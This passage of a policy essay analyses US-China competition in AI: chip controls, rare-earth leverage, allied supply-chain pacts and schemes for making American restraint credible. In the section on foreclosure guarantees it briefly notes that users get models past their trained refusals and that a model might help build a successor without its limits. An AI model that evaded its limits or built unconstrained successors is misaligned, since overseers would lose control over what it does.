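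Chan considers the lack of chip factories China's main bottleneck, and electricity can't make up for it. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. Every pass adds cost and a chance of error. If, for example, 95 percent of chips survived each pass, only 81 percent would survive four. Chinese chipmakers nevertheless hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML is barred from selling to China, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

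In 2024 China set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. A broader venture fund of $138 billion also covers robotics. The country's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led controls.

One sign of economic prebalancing is that a state pays extra to avoid depending on the hegemon, as China now does. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and the *Financial Times* reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that did.

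Paying extra for Chinese chips can be sensible insurance against an American cut-off. In an invented example, a budget buys 100 units of computing from Nvidia or 60 from Chinese makers. If China relies on Nvidia and Washington stops the sales, the same budget buys only 20, because Chinese makers have had too few customers to grow. Buying Chinese chips therefore yields more computing on average if the chance of a cut-off is above one half. By 2025 Washington had stopped sales of the A100, the H800 and the H20 in turn, so a Chinese planner could easily have put the chance higher.

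China is also building up its armed forces. Its official military budget has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2022, and at a parade in September 2025 the army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. Chan notes that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. It's hard to call the buildup a response to the American lead in AI, since it began well before that lead existed. The chip programme is better evidence of balancing because its timing closely follows American measures.

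### Rare earths

China has also put direct pressure on the United States. China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and processes 90 percent of rare earths, according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. In much of the recent trade dispute, one government has restricted exports and the other has retaliated.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | The United States extends its chip controls to high-bandwidth memory |
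| 3 December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | After new American tariffs, China requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| September 2025 | The United States extends its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it |
| October 2025 | China adds five rare earths and claims control over foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |
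| November 2025 | After Trump and Xi Jinping meet in South Korea, both sides suspend their latest measures for a year |

China's October rules copied an American method. The United States has long claimed control over foreign chips made with its technology, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. The Chinese rules also singled out buyers who would use rare earths for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses, so China could have pressured the American AI industry through that industry's suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea.

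China used minerals as leverage to get the United States to suspend its blacklist rule. No alliance had got Washington to take back an export control before. This looks like soft balancing in the strict sense, since China used economic measures against the stronger state and changed that state's behaviour. Lonergan and Jensen, who wrote the CSIS report, think the episode shows the danger of an American AI strategy that relies on trade restrictions.

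China has eased the pressure from its export controls but not removed it. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October rules, but only to 10 January 2027, while it negotiates a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it did the same for gallium, germanium and antimony, until 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But China kept its ban on sales to American military users and still requires licences for the seven rare earths it listed in April 2025, including two that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in missiles and electric cars.

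This kind of pressure gets weaker with use because it gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. The October rules also covered buyers in every country, and two months later the United States and six partners launched a grouping to reduce their dependence on such supplies. Waltz's warning applies to China as well, since other states began to resist once it used its dominance in minerals.

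### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The Chinese government has told its industries to adopt AI quickly but has said little about superintelligence. In Chan's view, its policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. China launched its "AI Plus" programme in 2025 to promote these uses.

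Chinese companies also compete on more than the power of their models. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that limited resources and government priorities have led developers to pursue several kinds of progress:

- **Efficiency.** Many Chinese models activate only a part of the network for each piece of text, which saves computing. Developers also store a model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory but can make the answers worse.
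- **Adoption.** Companies give away models that anyone can download and adapt.
- **Physical uses.** The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese car companies are trying such robots on their assembly lines.

Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company. An analysis by JPMorganChase concludes that American companies are trying to win by building the most capable models, while China is trying to win through widespread use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that the two countries have different goals, and that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn.

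Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to AGI, according to the usual English translation, though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence, and DeepSeek also talks about AGI. If either company succeeded, the government could take over the technology whether or not it had planned for it.

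The more serious problem is that China might behave much the same way even if it wanted to race. Chan himself says that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because they are short of chips and capital. A government that cannot win a contest of computing power has good reason to play it down. Offensive realists expect a great power that is behind to hold back until its chances improve, so they would give little weight to its modest statements.

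China has so far let its companies publish open models, which American laboratories can study. A government that expected the next few models to decide who rules the world would probably not allow this. Chinese leaders probably do not believe that a decisive lead is close, or at least do not base their policy on it. American chip sales suggest the same about Washington. How Chinese leaders use additional chips will be better evidence of their aims. If Huawei and Cambricon meet their targets and the state puts most of the new chips into a few huge training projects, the view that China is not racing will need revising.

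### Open models and proposals for global rules

Open models can free other states from American suppliers, even if nobody releases them for that purpose. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service.

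It's doubtful that giving AI models away counts as soft balancing, because Chinese companies have commercial reasons to do it. They have too little computing power to serve the whole world from their own data centres, and few foreign customers would pay high prices for the second-best model. The practice still affects American power, but China's own gain is limited because it could only withhold future models, not take back those that other countries have already downloaded.

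China has proposed global rules and institutions for AI. In 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. The United States was among its more than 140 sponsors, so the resolution can hardly have been aimed against it. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and suggested basing it in Shanghai.

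Chinese officials contrast these proposals with American ones. When ten countries signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, China's foreign ministry replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles, as reported in 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading" the supply chain. China's criticism is less persuasive because it recently claimed control over other countries' goods on the grounds that they contained Chinese rare earths.

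In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) see China as a defender of many existing international institutions that has also tried to build new ones, "with only partial success". They expect states to compete increasingly through institutions and economic measures because nuclear weapons make war too dangerous. They also think a single power is unlikely to monopolise a decisive technology soon, since advanced technologies spread quickly. There is little sign that Chinese diplomacy has constrained the United States in AI, and China has gained more leverage from its minerals than from diplomatic resolutions.

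### States that join the American supply chain

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. According to Hudson Institute, the six founding partners were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next. India signed the group's declaration in February 2026, and the European Commission announced in June that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that the declaration had 25 signatories by August and that 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

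On 15 November, ten of these countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to share the task of securing AI technologies and the ports, power systems and networks that support them, and proposed five working groups. The declaration does not name China. The UAE signed too, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

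The members of Pax Silica have promised each other little so far. They have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网 notes. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. The four biggest American investors in AI plan to spend 2,600 times that amount in 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, prefers to stress flexibility and told the news agency IANS that the grouping was a "two-way street" (interview carried in Prokerala's *AI security*, 2026).

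The growing list of members is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, because signing requires little of a government, which may do it just to stay on good terms with Washington. How much states spend and what they give up are better evidence of alignment.

The UAE has done the most to align itself with the United States. Its state-owned investor MGX is a partner in Stargate, the American data-centre venture, and in May 2025 the two countries announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The UAE's leading AI company, G42, had earlier sold its shares in Chinese companies and begun removing Chinese equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. This is close to what Schweller called bandwagoning for profit, because the UAE faced no American military threat and gave up ties to China in return for chips and investment from the United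 States.

Japan has more to fear from China than from the United States, so it works with the United States mostly to balance against China. In July 2023 it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, a step widely understood to be aimed at China. In 2025 it promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. It also plans to spend more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) on its own chip and AI industries by 2030.

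### States that build their own capacity

European governments worry about depending on American companies, and their main response is to build AI data centres in Europe. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven gigafactories and about €30 billion, according to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. That sum, to be spent over several years, is about a twentieth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

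France has been the most ambitious EU member. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, nearly all of it private. But the largest pledge, of €30 billion to €50 billion, came from the UAE, and a Canadian investment firm promised another €20 billion. Mistral, the best-known European developer of AI models, is also French, and ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025.

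In March 2024 India approved a national AI programme of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion). By 2025 it had arranged for Indian researchers and companies to rent about 38,000 chips at subsidised prices, and it is paying Indian companies to train models in the country's languages.

These projects reduce dependence on American cloud companies and models, but most of them need American chips. A European government that opens a data centre full of Nvidia processors can keep its data at home and choose its own models, but the US government could stop it from buying the next generation of chips. China's effort goes much further because it wants to make the chips and the machines that make them. China is clearly balancing internally, while Europe and India have only started to.

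Europe has one source of power that the United States lacks, because no American company can replace ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains weakly because it has no coherent policy on chips. The Dutch government, the Commission and the other member states would have to act together to use ASML against American pressure, and so far most of the pressure has come from the United States.

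### States that deal with both sides

Many governments that cooperate with the United States also use Chinese AI. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, yet in November 2025 its national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. India, another member, said in January 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Companies in Japan, a US ally, also build on Chinese models.

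Saudi Arabia buys American AI chips but also uses Chinese models. The state-backed company Humain buys Nvidia chips and has said it will not buy from Huawei, while the state oil company Aramco has run DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. American chips are better and Chinese models are cheaper. Running an open model on Saudi machines also does not obviously give China much leverage over Saudi Arabia.

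Malaysia had less freedom to act. On 19 May 2025, a week after Washington warned against using Huawei chips, a deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI system with them. Her office withdrew the statement the next day.

Poorer states often have no comparable choice to make. In a November essay, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that most of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and control AI. Some governments have asked for a share of the responsibility, though it would be a stretch to call this balancing. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), issued on 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself.

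### Whether American pressure has changed their choices

The United States has got several partners to give up business with China. After the first Trump administration objected, the Netherlands never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. In 2023 the Dutch began requiring licences for some older models too, and in early 2024 they partly withdrew a licence they had already granted. G42 broke with Chinese companies after warnings from American officials and members of Congress. Malaysia also backed away from business with China, within a day.

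Washington is also pressing its allies to weaken their own AI rules, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement on AI opportunity, signed by 35 countries, as committing them to favor growth over strict regulation. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI law in November 2025, but European companies had also asked for this, so it's hard to say how much American pressure influenced the proposal.

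Rougher treatment by the United States has not so far driven its partners away. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, and within days Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years. India did not change sides, although a defensive realist might have predicted that it would. In February 2026 it agreed a trade deal with the United States and joined Pax Silica. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) took India's joining as another sign that the two countries were repairing relations after a turbulent year.

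Europe's behaviour is even harder to explain with Waltz's theory. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. He soon withdrew the threat. Five months later the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU. In November the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the *Financial Times* expected Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to follow that week. All four were among the countries Trump had threatened. Some EU members did worry that the American rules were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate, according to 凤凰网.

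A threat to an ally's territory should alarm other states more than a lead in chatbots, yet they responded by cooperating more closely on AI. Europeans rely on American protection against Russia, and they need American chips even to build the data centres meant to make them more independent. States in that position can resent the leader but be too dependent to risk a quarrel with it. If European projects reduce that dependence, the same treatment could provoke a different response in ten years.

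### Whether a coalition has formed

No coalition has formed against the United States in AI. China and Russia cooperate, but they have not combined their chip industries or promised to defend each other's data centres. The closest thing to a rival group is BRICS, whose leaders called in July 2025 for the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI. But two of its members, India and the UAE, joined the American-led Pax Silica within eight months.

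The other states' responses are harder to classify. A government that buys American chips because they are the best available is simply trading. A state bandwagons when it gives up something valuable, such as its Chinese suppliers, to side with the leader. Hedging lies between the two. A state hedges when it works with the leader but also pays for an alternative in case the relationship goes wrong. The table applies these definitions to five of the cases.

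| State | What it has given up or paid for | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Dropped Chinese equipment and holdings in return for American chips and investment | Bandwagoning for profit |
| Japan | Restricted sales to China; pays for its own chip industry | Balancing against China, with some hedging |
| EU | Plans seven gigafactories; lets the United States influence its exports to China | Hedging |
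| India | Subsidises its own models and uses DeepSeek's; joined Pax Silica | Hedging |
| Singapore | Little; works with the United States and builds on Qwen | Hedging and ordinary trade |

The number of countries on the American side can mislead. Japan, South Korea, Australia and India all have more reason to fear China than the United States, so their membership in Pax Silica reflects Chinese power in Asia more than the appeal of American AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the initiative as an attempt to bring trusted partners together to compete with China. On this reading, a loose coalition is balancing in AI against China, the challenger, rather than against the United States.

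Levy and Thompson's account of sea powers fits this pattern better than Waltz's warning does. The leading supplier of AI is far from most of its customers, sells them something they want, and can help them against a neighbour. Buck-passing probably plays a part too. Chinese developers pay to develop an alternative to American models, and other states can use it for free while staying on good terms with Washington. As long as they can, they have less need to resist the American lead themselves.

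Only China's response looks like the punishment Waltz described. It has cost American companies much of a very large market, and it may end with a second complete chip industry that the United States cannot control. Chan expects American controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps to speed up China's chipmaking in the longer run. But the evidence is mixed for China too, because it already wanted its own chip industry eight years before the 2022 controls, and an ambitious great power might have built one even if the leading state had been far more restrained.

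## Whether states hold back from AI power they could have

China's drive to make its own chips suggests that a leading state can harm itself by using its power. Defensive realists advise a state in that position to show restraint, which means choosing not to seek, or not to use, power it could have.

In discussions of AI, people use "restraint" for three different policies. A state can decline to build a capability, for example by stopping short of superintelligence. It can build the capability but promise never to use it to threaten other states' survival. Or it can reduce its military commitments abroad. A country that brought its troops home while training the world's strongest models would be restrained in its foreign policy but not in AI, and its rivals might fear it just as much.

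A government that holds back may not want the power it passes up. Restraint counts against Mearsheimer's theory only if a state passes up valuable power that it could have had at a tolerable risk. If governments are following defensive realist advice, fear of provoking rivals should also be one of their reasons.

### Fewer commitments abroad

In a January 2026 CSIS report, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a foreign policy of restraint on defensive realist grounds. They think the United States is already very safe, partly because of its nuclear weapons, so a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to endanger the American homeland. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. They also expect AI to change economic power above all, which favours spending on data centres, energy and supply chains at home over military operations abroad.

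Under this strategy, Washington would welcome Europe's efforts to defend itself, rely less on trade restrictions, and replace some traditional alliances with looser economic partnerships among states, companies and investment funds. If drones and software can do the work of soldiers and intelligence officers, the Pentagon could also shrink without losing fighting power.

The plan is weakest on chips. Lonergan and Jensen concede that the United States cannot easily bring home the expertise of firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. All three are close to China, and American forces help deter attacks on them. An economic partnership would not stop a blockade of Taiwan, so if the United States reduced its commitments in East Asia, it would have to accept a greater risk of losing the chips its AI industry depends on.

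Cheaper military power might make restraint less likely. A president who can send drones instead of soldiers risks fewer American lives and may intervene more often. Lonergan and Jensen observe that American military operations seem to be increasing under Trump, despite his talk of reducing burdens abroad. They also admit that advocates of restraint have said little about private companies, which want foreign markets, data and talent even when the government wants self-sufficiency.

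Their strategy would do little to reassure a government that fears American AI, because they still want the United States to seek global leadership in it. They can be relaxed about China's progress because they assume nuclear deterrence will survive. Fearon's arguments support that assumption for now, but people who expect superintelligence to disarm nuclear powers would reject it, along with much of the case for fewer commitments.

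### Agreements between the United States and China

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted this policy two years earlier, and nothing suggests that China planned to give the decision to a machine. Both remained free to use AI for early warning, targeting and advice to commanders. They gave up almost nothing, and a wish to avoid accidents explains the statement better than a fear of provoking each other.

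US and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, but no formal round seems to have followed in 2025. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), but they signed nothing on AI at the time (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Neither government's summary of the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

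In September, China and the United States discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

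After another summit in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A drone swarm defending a ship, for instance, might not count as a major action. Both countries also give up little by making the pledge now, because generals have their own reasons for wanting to approve large operations. They would give up much more if AI began to fight so fast that waiting for human approval lost battles.

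Neither the talks nor the pledge has slowed the competition. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

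Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This resembles Jervis's concern that states alarm each other by accident, but Bessent did not suggest that the American lead itself was the problem. Former American officials gave Chow a more self-interested reason to talk, that Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China has its own reason to propose joint rules, since limits on the most advanced AI would hold back the leader more than the follower.

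The talks may still matter later, because officials who already meet regularly would find it easier to negotiate an agreement that requires larger concessions. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the new institutions for dealing with mutual vulnerabilities one of the May summit's profound achievements.

Wider commitments on military AI have been weaker. The United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military use at a summit in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the follow-up document in Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined to sign the next one, in Spain in February 2026. At the United Nations, the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but voted against one in 2025. None of these texts was binding or prohibited a weapon that either country was building.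 Avoiding even these promises suggests that both countries are keeping their options open, as offensive realists would expect.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

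*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the request to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it but believed they might with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all three companies paused. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

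If the reports are right, the government asked American companies to stop developing a capability that any spy agency would want. But a team working with the NSA could continue the research, so the United States would be tightening control of the capability rather than giving it up. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and American banks and government offices depend on the same encryption as everyone else. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials worried about frightening China. Offensive realists would expect a state to guard such a discovery closely.

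VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. That could be costly for the companies, some of which already withhold models for their own reasons. The state would be holding back only if it also declined to use the models itself, and the NSA may still have access to models that the public cannot use.

### Making restraint believable

Even a government that sincerely wanted to hold back would have trouble convincing its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, an outcome they doubt is certain or even likely. They suggest it could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use its AI to destroy other countries' independence.

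They see two main obstacles. A promise made now may not bind a state later, because penalties that look severe today could seem trivial once AI has made that state much stronger, richer and safer. Leaders also change, and those who stay may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

A state can try to make its promise credible by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of these costly signals, which differ in when the state bears the cost and whether it can avoid it.

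| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | Only if the damage to its reputation outweighs the gains from attacking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI follow that vow | No, because it would gladly pay to look harmless until it was ready |
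| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | No, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Valuable assets left with another country | Yes, if losing the assets would hurt more than the attack would gain |

This analysis weakens Glaser's argument that cooperation reveals a state's motives. An aggressive state that expects a decisive advantage has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked early, so it will copy any gesture that a peaceful state would be willing to make. A penalty for breaking the promise can still work, because it leaves even an aggressive state worse off if it attacks.

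Changes of leadership can undo a promise with a weaker penalty. In the model that Patell and Guest use, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from losing its independence. Suppose those harms are 30 and 100, so the limit is 30 percent. If each new administration has a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one is aggressive is 27 percent over three administrations and 34 percent over four. The rival might therefore trust the promise for three administrations but not for four. This assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise. If the penalty were large enough to stop even an aggressive government, it would matter much less who was in office.

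The United States could also remove its own ability to attack. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Developers might strip dangerous abilities out of a model, or train it to refuse to help with an attack even at its operator's request. The military might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Weapons that disable themselves on entering a rival's territory would be simpler, because it is easier to determine a missile's location than who started a war.

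These guarantees have serious gaps. Users regularly get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse. A harmless-looking research model might invent a technology that people could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Requiring every later model to inherit the guarantee would close that last gap, but it could also lock in a mistake that humans could no longer correct.

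Patell and Guest suggest starting with more ordinary measures. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand more say over secret weapons programmes and the use of force. A law worded like a 2014 bill might miss an AI-run first strike, because the bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such a strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival, which might take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

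Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent some attacks when a rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall risk to its independence is 24 percent. If American measures reduce the last figure to 40 percent, the risk falls to 16 percent. In the earlier example of preventive attack, missile strikes made sense above a risk of 20 percent and sabotage above 2 percent. The measures would therefore remove the rival's reason for missile strikes, but not for sabotage.

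### Leaving chips in another country

One of the more ambitious proposals uses computing power as a deposit that the United States would forfeit by attacking. The United States would first house a large number of its AI chips in a country it had little control over. American companies would keep using them remotely to train and run models. Remote use matters because the deposit has to stay in place indefinitely. If the United States got it back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait and attack the next day.

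Washington would then promise not to use AI against other states' survival, and the host would seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke the promise. This deters an attack only if the United States values the chips more than what it would gain by attacking. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and the chips at 120. If it is certain to lose the chips, attacking leaves it 20 worse off, so it holds back. If the host has only a 75 percent chance of acting in time, the expected loss is 90, and attacking leaves the government 10 better off. At those odds, the chips would have to be worth more than 133 to deter it.

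The United States might also try to take the chips back by force while it attacked its rival. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of the attack, so American forces would have to succeed against both targets at once. This is harder than attacking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage it.

The deposit would also have to keep pace with American power. A country that dominated the world could replace lost chips fairly quickly, so their price today is a poor measure of how much the loss would hurt. The threat to destroy the chips would be more convincing if the attack depended on them, because destroying them might then make the attack fail. The United States would have to keep adding new chips as the old ones became obsolete, and avoid building enough at home to do without the deposit.

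Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this. The host could use the chips for blackmail or give in to Chinese pressure, and a false alarm could destroy much of the American AI industry. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the idea is far outside normal national security policy. American policy has often had the opposite aim. The January 2025 rule, since abandoned, was meant to keep much of the computing power at home. American chips are now going to the Gulf, but no host there has the right to destroy them if Washington attacks someone.

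### What the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty can teach

The United States has previously given up a military option for fear of provoking a rival. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, it and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against missiles, and limited themselves to two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site each. American technology was generally ahead, though the Soviets already had a defence around Moscow. Since 1967 American officials had argued that a nationwide defence would lead the Soviets to build more missiles to overwhelm it, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. Fear of provoking a rival is a defensive realist motive, and it is missing from the recent agreements on AI.

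The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because many scientists doubted that the American defences would work. The Senate had approved them in 1969 only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The United States finished its one permitted site in 1975 and closed it within months. Both countries also kept adding warheads to their missiles. The treaty is good evidence that fear of provoking a rival can influence a great power, but weaker evidence that a great power will give up an advantage it could have had.

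Both obstacles that Patell and Guest describe eventually appeared. By 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the United States had new leaders who wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia could do little about it then, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response. Still, the treaty had lasted thirty years, and a promise about AI might need to last only until rivals caught up.

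The treaty was also fairly easy to check. Missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar. Neither side could build a nationwide defence quickly or secretly, so the other would have had time to respond.

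Some of this applies to AI, since the largest data centres are as hard to hide as the radars were. But inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, and companies would not want to reveal their methods. Patell and Guest point out that a rival must be confident that the models it knows about cannot or will not help with an attack, and that no powerful models exist in secret. A model that passed inspection might not stay safe, since its owner could cheaply retrain it to remove its limits.

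Verifying limits on AI would also leave less room for error than verifying limits on missile interceptors did. Ten hidden interceptors would have made little difference to a treaty that allowed a hundred. But if a country had 10 million advanced chips and needed 100,000 for a dangerous training run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips to rule out such a run. If better methods reduced the need to about 2,000 chips, the number DeepSeek reported using for V3, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.98 percent.

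In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons. The convention that banned them, also from 1972, did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons programme after signing it. Special hardware could help by limiting what AI chips can do, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such technology may need several years of development. If a state gained a decisive lead before then, rivals would have to rely on promises they could not check.

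## What domestic politics and companies explain that realism does not

Neither version of structural realism explains well why Washington let China buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in 2026, and Waltz never meant his theory to explain such decisions. An explanation may lie in domestic politics, with the officials who make policy and the companies that profit from it.

### How interest groups sell a threat

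In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often expand until they harm themselves. His answer starts with groups that gain from expansion, military spending or economic self-sufficiency, such as an industry or a branch of the armed forces. These groups support one another's programmes, a practice called logrolling, and tell the public that the whole package is necessary for national survival.

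An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Ten groups share a country's costs equally, and each wants a programme that is worth $10 billion to itself but costs the country $15 billion. Any one programme would lose a vote nine to one. But if six groups back each other's programmes, each of them gains $10 billion and pays a tenth of the $90 billion cost, for a net gain of $1 billion. The other four lose $9 billion each. If the six programmes also provoke a rival, and the response costs the country another $20 billion, even the six groups end up worse off.

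Kelly (2012) stresses in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* that none of these groups wants a war, but their demands add up to something more belligerent than any intended. They may not stop even when the policy starts to hurt them. According to Jack Snyder, the people who promote such justifications often come to believe them, and so does the public, which makes it hard to learn from failure.

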